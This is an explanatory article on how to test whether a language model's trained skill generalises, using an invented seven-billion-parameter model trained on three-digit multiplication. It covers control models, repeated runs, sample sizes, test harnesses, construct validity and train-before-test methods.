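An evaluation can show that a skill transfers by comparing the trained model with control models on new problems that differ from the training task to varying degrees. A higher score on one test isn't enough, because memorised answers, a better answer format or a partial shortcut could also have produced it. Suppose developers use SFT to train an open model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 products of three-digit numbers with written steps, such as 638 × 274 = 174,812, and want to know how far the skill extends. This model and its scores are invented.

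### State the claim first

A claim about transfer should specify the skill, its range and the conditions. For example, developers might claim that after a particular course of training, the model can multiply any two whole numbers of up to five digits, presented in symbols or in a sentence, by writing out its steps without a calculator and within 4,000 tokens. "The model has learned to multiply" is too vague to test. The developers should also decide in advance what result would count against the claim. Otherwise, they could run many tests, pick one on which the model improved and present it as the skill they had meant to test.

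*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. When a term has no agreed definition, the paper recommends stating what it excludes, for example that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning. The multiplication claim excludes division, so a failure at division wouldn't refute it, but a success would be evidence of further transfer.

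### Write new problems for every rung

The training set contains about 2.5% of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so the developers can easily generate new products, as long as they leave out reversed training pairs such as 274 × 638. A model that had only memorised its training products would get almost none of the new ones right.

Random new products are still a weak test, because a model can solve most of them by reusing familiar steps, as Shintani's lookup baseline did with sums. A stronger test leaves a whole pattern out of training. For example, the developers could exclude every product whose middle column, including the carry, adds up to more than 150. In 897 × 978, that column adds up to 7 × 9 + 9 × 7 + 8 × 8 + 12 = 202, where 12 is the carry. These products have large digits and may be harder anyway, so the developers should also train a second copy of the model on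 data that includes such products. If the second copy does much better on them, the first had not learned a procedure that covers them.

The full test set would then include:

- New three-digit products: 417 × 286
- Products with the excluded pattern: 897 × 978
- Longer numbers: 5,831 × 4,627, and products of five-digit numbers
- New wording: A warehouse has 417 shelves with 286 boxes each. How many boxes is that?
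- Another operation: 119,262 ÷ 286
- A combination of skills: In the same warehouse, 1,150 boxes are empty and the rest weigh 12 kilograms each. What do the full boxes weigh together?
- Another domain: short programming problems
- Questions without arithmetic but with the same answer format: In what year did the Second World War end?

Scores on the last kind should not improve if the model has learned only multiplication. If they rise too, the model has probably learned something about how to answer.

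A generator can produce new problems for each evaluation, so models can't have trained on the exact items. A program should check the answers, and people should check the wording. Each story also needs several phrasings. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing questions largely preserved model rankings, but suggested that the original benchmarks may overestimate the models' abilities. A transfer claim is about how much a score changes, so a stable ranking alone can't support it.

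### Match the difficulty

The symbolic problems and the word problems should use the same pairs of numbers, so that harder arithmetic can't explain a difference in scores. The mix of problems should also stay the same across comparisons. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) simulated 100 test sets of 1,000 questions for each of four ways of choosing the questions. The way they were chosen changed the models' scores and could change which of two models scored higher.

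The developers can't match length in this way, because length is what the test varies. They can instead calculate how much accuracy should fall if the model uses the same procedure for more steps. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes 9 single-digit multiplications, two four-digit numbers 16, and two five-digit numbers 25. If the model solves a fraction $p$ of three-digit problems and each step is equally reliable, it should solve about $p^{16/9}$ of four-digit problems and $p^{25/9}$ of five-digit problems. For $p$ = 90%, that is 83% and 75%. This estimate ignores mistakes in the additions, so real scores could be somewhat lower. A score of 70% on five-digit problems would be consistent with a general procedure, but a score of 5% would not.

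### Train control models

The original model is a poor baseline, because almost any further training can change how it answers. Krishna and colleagues, for example, raised GSM8K scores several points by training on product reviews. Three kinds of control can show how much of a gain is unrelated to multiplication.

A format control learns only the layout of the answers. Each training prompt contains a multiplication problem and its result, and the model has to copy the result into the final line, so it gets no practice in multiplying.

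A control model should be trained on an unrelated task with written steps, such as putting lists of words in alphabetical order. It should receive about as many examples, tokens and updates as the multiplication model. Its gain is an estimate of what longer answers and additional training contribute.

The third control, for RL, uses random rewards. The developers would run RL twice on the same multiplication questions, once rewarding correct answers and once assigning rewards at random. The average gain in the second run is the part of the improvement that didn't require information about the right answers. Even if the second run produced no gain, the model might still have had the ability before training.

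Suppose the original model gets 30% of the warehouse problems right, the format control 48%, the alphabetical-order control 50% and the multiplication model 62%. The multiplication model gains 32 points over the original, but only 12 over the alphabetical-order control. Subtraction is a rough method because the effects may not be additive. A cleaner design is to give every copy the format training first, then train one on multiplication and another on the unrelated task.

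### Repeat the training

Two training runs with the same data can reach very different accuracies, because the order of the examples and other random choices differ. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, 16 runs with random rewards started from an accuracy of 13.5%. The average gain was 4.5 points, but the best run reached 80%, so publishing only that run would have meant reporting a gain of 66.5 points.

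The developers should therefore train each model several times with different random seeds and report every run. More test problems can't replace more runs. If the gains from five runs have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard error of their average is $6/\sqrt{5}$, or 2.7 points, even with a million test problems. The 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of that average.

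Evaluations should also use base models from at least two families, because the same training problems can help one model and harm another, as they did with Qwen and Gemma. Models also split numbers into tokens differently, so a failure on longer numbers might come from one model's tokenization.

### Record how every attempt ends

Pass@1 measures how reliably the model multiplies, and Pass@N shows whether it could sometimes multiply correctly before training. Multiplication suits this comparison because answers with five or more digits are very rarely guessed by luck. If the original model gets 15% of products right in one attempt and 85% within 256 attempts, and the trained model gets 90% right in one, training has mainly made it more reliable. If the original model never solves a product in 256 attempts, training may have added something, but the original model's success rate on that product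 could still be as high as about 1.2%.

An evaluation should sort every attempt into one of five categories: right, wrong, unreadable, refused or cut off at the length limit. Suppose the original model gets 40% right and 35% wrong, and 25% of its answers are unreadable. After training, it gets 62% right and 38% wrong. The usual calculation counts unreadable answers as wrong and gives a gain of 22 points. But if they all contained the right product, the original model's real accuracy was 65%, and training lowered it by 3 points. The developers can narrow this range by reading a sample of the unreadable answers.

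Some grading programs can count a cut-off response as a wrong answer. Długosz and colleagues, following the original GSM-Symbolic study, used a program that looked for a set phrase before the answer and took the last number in the response if the phrase was missing. When a response stops halfway through a multiplication, that number may be an intermediate result, which the program would mark wrong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing grading programs for accuracy and bias, separately testing whether the model can follow the format, and allowing retries.

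### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what we would expect if only one explanation were true. A partial heuristic here is a rule that works for many three-digit products, such as combining an estimate of the product's size with the correct last digit.

| Test | Memorised products | Answer format only | Partial heuristics | General procedure | What the test tells apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
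| Training products | Nearly all right | Same as format control | Mostly right | Mostly right | Very little |
| New three-digit products | No gain | Same as format control | Large gain, with weak spots | Large gain | Memorisation from heuristics or a procedure |
| Excluded digit pattern | No gain | Same as format control | Well below the copy that practised it | Close to that copy | Heuristics from a procedure |
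| Five-digit products | No gain | Same as format control | Far below the calculated rate | Near the calculated rate | Heuristics from a procedure |
| New products in a sentence | No gain | Same as format control | Gain if the model reads the problem correctly | Gain if the model reads the problem correctly | Reading errors from calculation errors |
| Combined problems | No gain | Same as format control | Gain when the product is of a familiar kind | Gain if the model can do the other steps | Little by itself |
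| Division or programming | No gain | Same as format control | Probably no gain | Possible gain | Nothing by itself |
| Same format, no arithmetic | No gain | Gain | No gain | No gain | Format learning from the rest |
| Wrong answers | Products from other training examples | The same mistakes as before | Right size and last digit, wrong digits between them | Isolated slips, more often in longer problems | Heuristics from a procedure |

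Real models will show a mixture of these results. Most training on multiplication also teaches the answer format, so the model with a general procedure would probably improve a little on the questions without arithmetic too. The most useful tests are the excluded pattern and the five-digit products, because heuristics and a general procedure can produce identical scores on new three-digit products. Neither test can show whether training taught the procedure or brought out one the model already had. Developers need the original model's Pass@N and the controls to investigate that, and even those may not settle it.

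A model can also have a general procedure that works for only one format or length. Success on five-digit products is evidence of such a procedure for five digits, but it doesn't establish that the model can multiply fifty-digit numbers.

### How many problems are enough?

If a model gets 90 of 100 problems right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{100}} = 0.03,$$

or 3 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 84% to 96%, so a score of 87% on a second set of 100 problems could easily be due to chance.

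The number of problems needed to detect a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$ is approximately

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The factor 7.84 is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, where 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance threshold and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the result is 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770 independent problems in each condition. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take only about 200 in each.

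Pairing reduces the number. If the original and the trained model answer the same problems, or if each altered problem has its own original, the evaluator can ignore the pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong. Only the changes matter. If $l$ is the share of pairs that go from right to wrong and $g$ is the share that go from wrong to right, then

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{(l+g)-(l-g)^2}{(l-g)^2}.$$

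In each row of this table, accuracy falls from 90% to 87%.

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7% | 8.7% | 1,770 |
| 5% | 2% | 600 |
| 3% | 0% | 250 |

The first row shows the case where the two answers in a pair are unrelated, so pairing gains nothing. Usually, a problem that is hard in one condition is also hard in the other, so fewer answers change. The last figure is rough because it depends on only seven or eight changed answers.

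These numbers are much larger than those some researchers use. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) found that when questions are selected from a larger test, ranking similar models consistently often takes as many as 250 of them. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, more than half of the comparisons between models with eight billion parameters were unlikely to give the same result as the full test. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

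Because variants of one template aren't independent evidence, they count for less than the same number of separate problems. With $k$ templates, $m$ variants of each and a correlation of $\rho$ between results from the same template, the effective number of problems is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If a test has 100 templates with 50 variants each, and results on variants of the same template have a correlation of 0.5, its 5,000 problems provide about as much information as 196 independent problems. Even an unlimited number of variants would raise this only to 200, so developers should write more templates rather than more variants. If they do use several variants, the analysis has to treat each template as a group, as the mixed-effects analysis of GSM-Symbolic did. Sampling repeated answers to the same problem has a similar limitation. With 256 answers to each of 100 products,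 a test gives a good estimate for those products, but it still samples only 100 products.

### The test harness is part of the measurement

A test harness is the software that sends problems to a model, sets its limits, runs any tools and grades the answers. If the harness includes a calculator, the original and trained models might both score 99% on three-digit products, and the measured transfer would be close to zero even if training had greatly improved unaided multiplication. On word problems, though, a calculator is useful because it removes calculation errors, so any remaining gap between the models must come mostly from reading, planning or use of the tool.

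A tight token limit can make a model look as if it has failed to generalise, because writing out the multiplication of five-digit numbers takes more tokens than it does for three-digit numbers. A more elaborate harness can also raise scores, as ProofCouncil did with GPT-6 Astra.

Długosz and colleagues cite work by Errica and colleagues (2025) in which changing a separator or letter case in the prompt drastically altered models' outputs. The developers should therefore run the original, control and trained models with the same settings, then repeat the comparison with a second prompt and a second harness. If multiplication training adds 30 points in one harness and 3 in the other, any claim about the gain has to specify the harness.

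### Does the test measure the skill it is named after?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits they can't observe directly, such as personality. Bean and colleagues apply it to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon, the task and the scoring. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the scoring checks whether the final answer matches exactly. A flaw in any of these parts can lead to a false claim about a model's ability, even if the score was calculated correctly.

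One example in the review is AIME, which doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that keep the calculations manageable. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. More than a quarter of the reviewed benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that happened to be available. Random or stratified sampling from a defined range of problems would be safer. For the multiplication model, stratified sampling means choosing a fixed number of products for each length and each amount of carrying.

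Bean and colleagues also describe two checks that a transfer study can use. Scores should correlate with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and less strongly with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). Similarly, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that two independently built benchmarks for the same skill should correlate strongly. It also argues that statistics aren't sufficient, and that the choice of tasks, questions and definitions of error needs a theoretical justification. A nomological network is a theory of how abilities relate to each other and to the tests that measure them. For multiplication, this theory is simple enough to write down, since columns and carries determine which products should be hard.

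Correlation can also mislead. If two tests require the answer in a box and some models never use the box, the scores will correlate whatever else the tests measure, so the test set should include the questions without arithmetic. More generally, construct validity provides a good list of things to check but no procedure for deciding when a test has passed. Just over half of the benchmarks in the review already offered some evidence of validity, ranging from realistic tasks to the designers' own view that their test was better.

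### Giving every model the same practice

Some models do well on a test because their developers trained them on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) proposed correcting for this by fine-tuning all the models on the same relevant data before testing them. After this adjustment, many abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models no longer seemed to.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried the method on 61 models from six families and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how similarly each pair of benchmarks ranked the models. It is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average $\tau$ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after training. If there are no ties, two benchmarks agreed on average about the order of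 roughly 76% of model pairs before training and 88% after. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, which suggests that they had disagreed largely because the models were unequally prepared for them.

After training, a single factor also accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the factor rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Large models are better than small ones at most tasks, so the factor doesn't show that training a given model on one skill, such as multiplication, improves its other skills. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks for anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve after fine-tuning, so the agreement might be lower on a less selective set.

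To apply this method to the multiplication model, the developers would give it, the original model and the controls the same 1,000 examples of division, then test them all on new divisions. If the multiplication model is still ahead, its earlier practice helped with more than the format. If the lead disappears, either it came only from format or the other models learned division from the examples and caught up. Testing after 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 examples would help, because a model with a relevant skill should need fewer examples. The score with no examples still matters most to someone who wants to use the model as it is. Zhang and colleagues likewise present their method as a measure of potential, to use alongside direct tests.

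The choice of practice data can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose an alternative that needs no separate training set. They first train the model with RL on one problem with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding responses that match the model's most common answer. The choice of the first problem changed the score by less than a point.

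With this method, an average gap of 27 points between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its fine-tuned versions nearly disappeared, though a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, but that learning from a strong teacher model can add more than familiarity.

The original model, however, had just been trained with RL on mathematics problems, so it may have learned the same skill as the fine-tuned versions, not just the format. The scores that produced the 27-point gap also came from several earlier papers, whose test settings may have differed. Qwen2.5 appears to have seen many MATH-500 questions in pretraining, and rewarding its most common answer could reinforce answers it remembers. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half the questions and testing on the other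 half, and the scores were very similar. But this check can't detect contamination, because the model may have seen both halves in pretraining.

### Predicting success on tasks nobody has tried

A model's average score on a benchmark reveals little about how it will do on an individual problem. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead rates each problem's demands and compares them with a model's abilities. It uses 18 demands, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science, each rated from 0 to 5 or above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

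A model's ability on one scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, measured on problems where no other demand is higher. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural-science knowledge was 4.3. Adding many hard problems to the test would lower the model's average score but should leave its measured ability about the same. The scheme also includes features that make a problem harder without requiring more skill. For example, getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, but each addition requires no more quantitative reasoning.

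For each of 15 language models, the researchers then trained a simple statistical model to predict from the ratings whether the language model would solve a problem. They measured the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a problem the language model solved received a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The average was 0.84 on problems like those in the training data, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A Llama model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the text of the problem did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, at 0.79. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o, but the 2025 preprint gives 0.88 as GPT-4o's AUROC, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

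This approach suits the far end of the ladder. If the multiplication model's quantitative-reasoning ability rose from 2.8 to 3.4 across many benchmarks, and the controls' did not, that would be good evidence of broad transfer. The approach is less suitable for the near end because the scale has only a few levels. It might give products of three-digit and five-digit numbers the same rating, even though a partial heuristic works on one and fails on the other. The ratings also reflect what people consider demanding, and no scale of human abilities describes a failure caused by four digits taking more than one token. Predictions got worse on new benchmarks mainly for the reasoning models, where AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. The predictions were therefore least reliable for the kind of model that transfer claims usually concern.

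### What internal evidence can add

Two models can reach the same answers by different methods. Measurements inside the network can sometimes distinguish these methods, and are most useful when they lead to a testable prediction. For example, if the multiplication model appears to combine an estimate of the product with its last digit, the developers can calculate which products need a more precise estimate and check whether the model fails on those. If switching off the same components lowers accuracy equally on three-digit products, five-digit products and the warehouse problems, the three tasks probably share part of a mechanism.

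Each kind of evidence needs its own control. A probe learns from correct answers, so it may learn the task itself instead of finding an answer the network had already worked out. Hewitt and Liang raised this problem in 2019, and Mao and colleagues discuss it. Training the same probe on a network with random weights, or on shuffled answers, shows how much the probe can learn on its own. In patching experiments, the control can be copying from a problem with different numbers but the same answer.

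Internal measurements don't always predict a model's errors much better than its text does. Mondorf and colleagues used a hidden-state score to find hard variants, and it predicted Llama 3.1 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.80. Comparing the text of a response with the text of correct ones gave 0.78.

### What outsiders can't test

Someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model can still use new problems on every rung, sample repeated answers, count refusals and vary the harness. If the company offers versions from before and after a round of training, they can compare the two, but they usually can't know what else changed. They can't train the controls or look inside the network. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service, which allows a limited version of train-before-test, though the company decides which methods and settings are available.

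Access to the weights makes the controls and internal measurements possible, but it doesn't reveal what was in the pretraining data. Without that data, researchers can show that training on 20,000 products improved the multiplication model's division, but not that the model had never been trained on examples combining the two. Testing on new problems rules out memorised answers to those exact problems, but the model may still have been trained on similar ones. With models such as OLMo, whose developers also publish the training data, researchers can search for related examples and repeat the training without them. Even then, removing every related example is difficult because multiplication and division appear together in textbooks, invoices and code.
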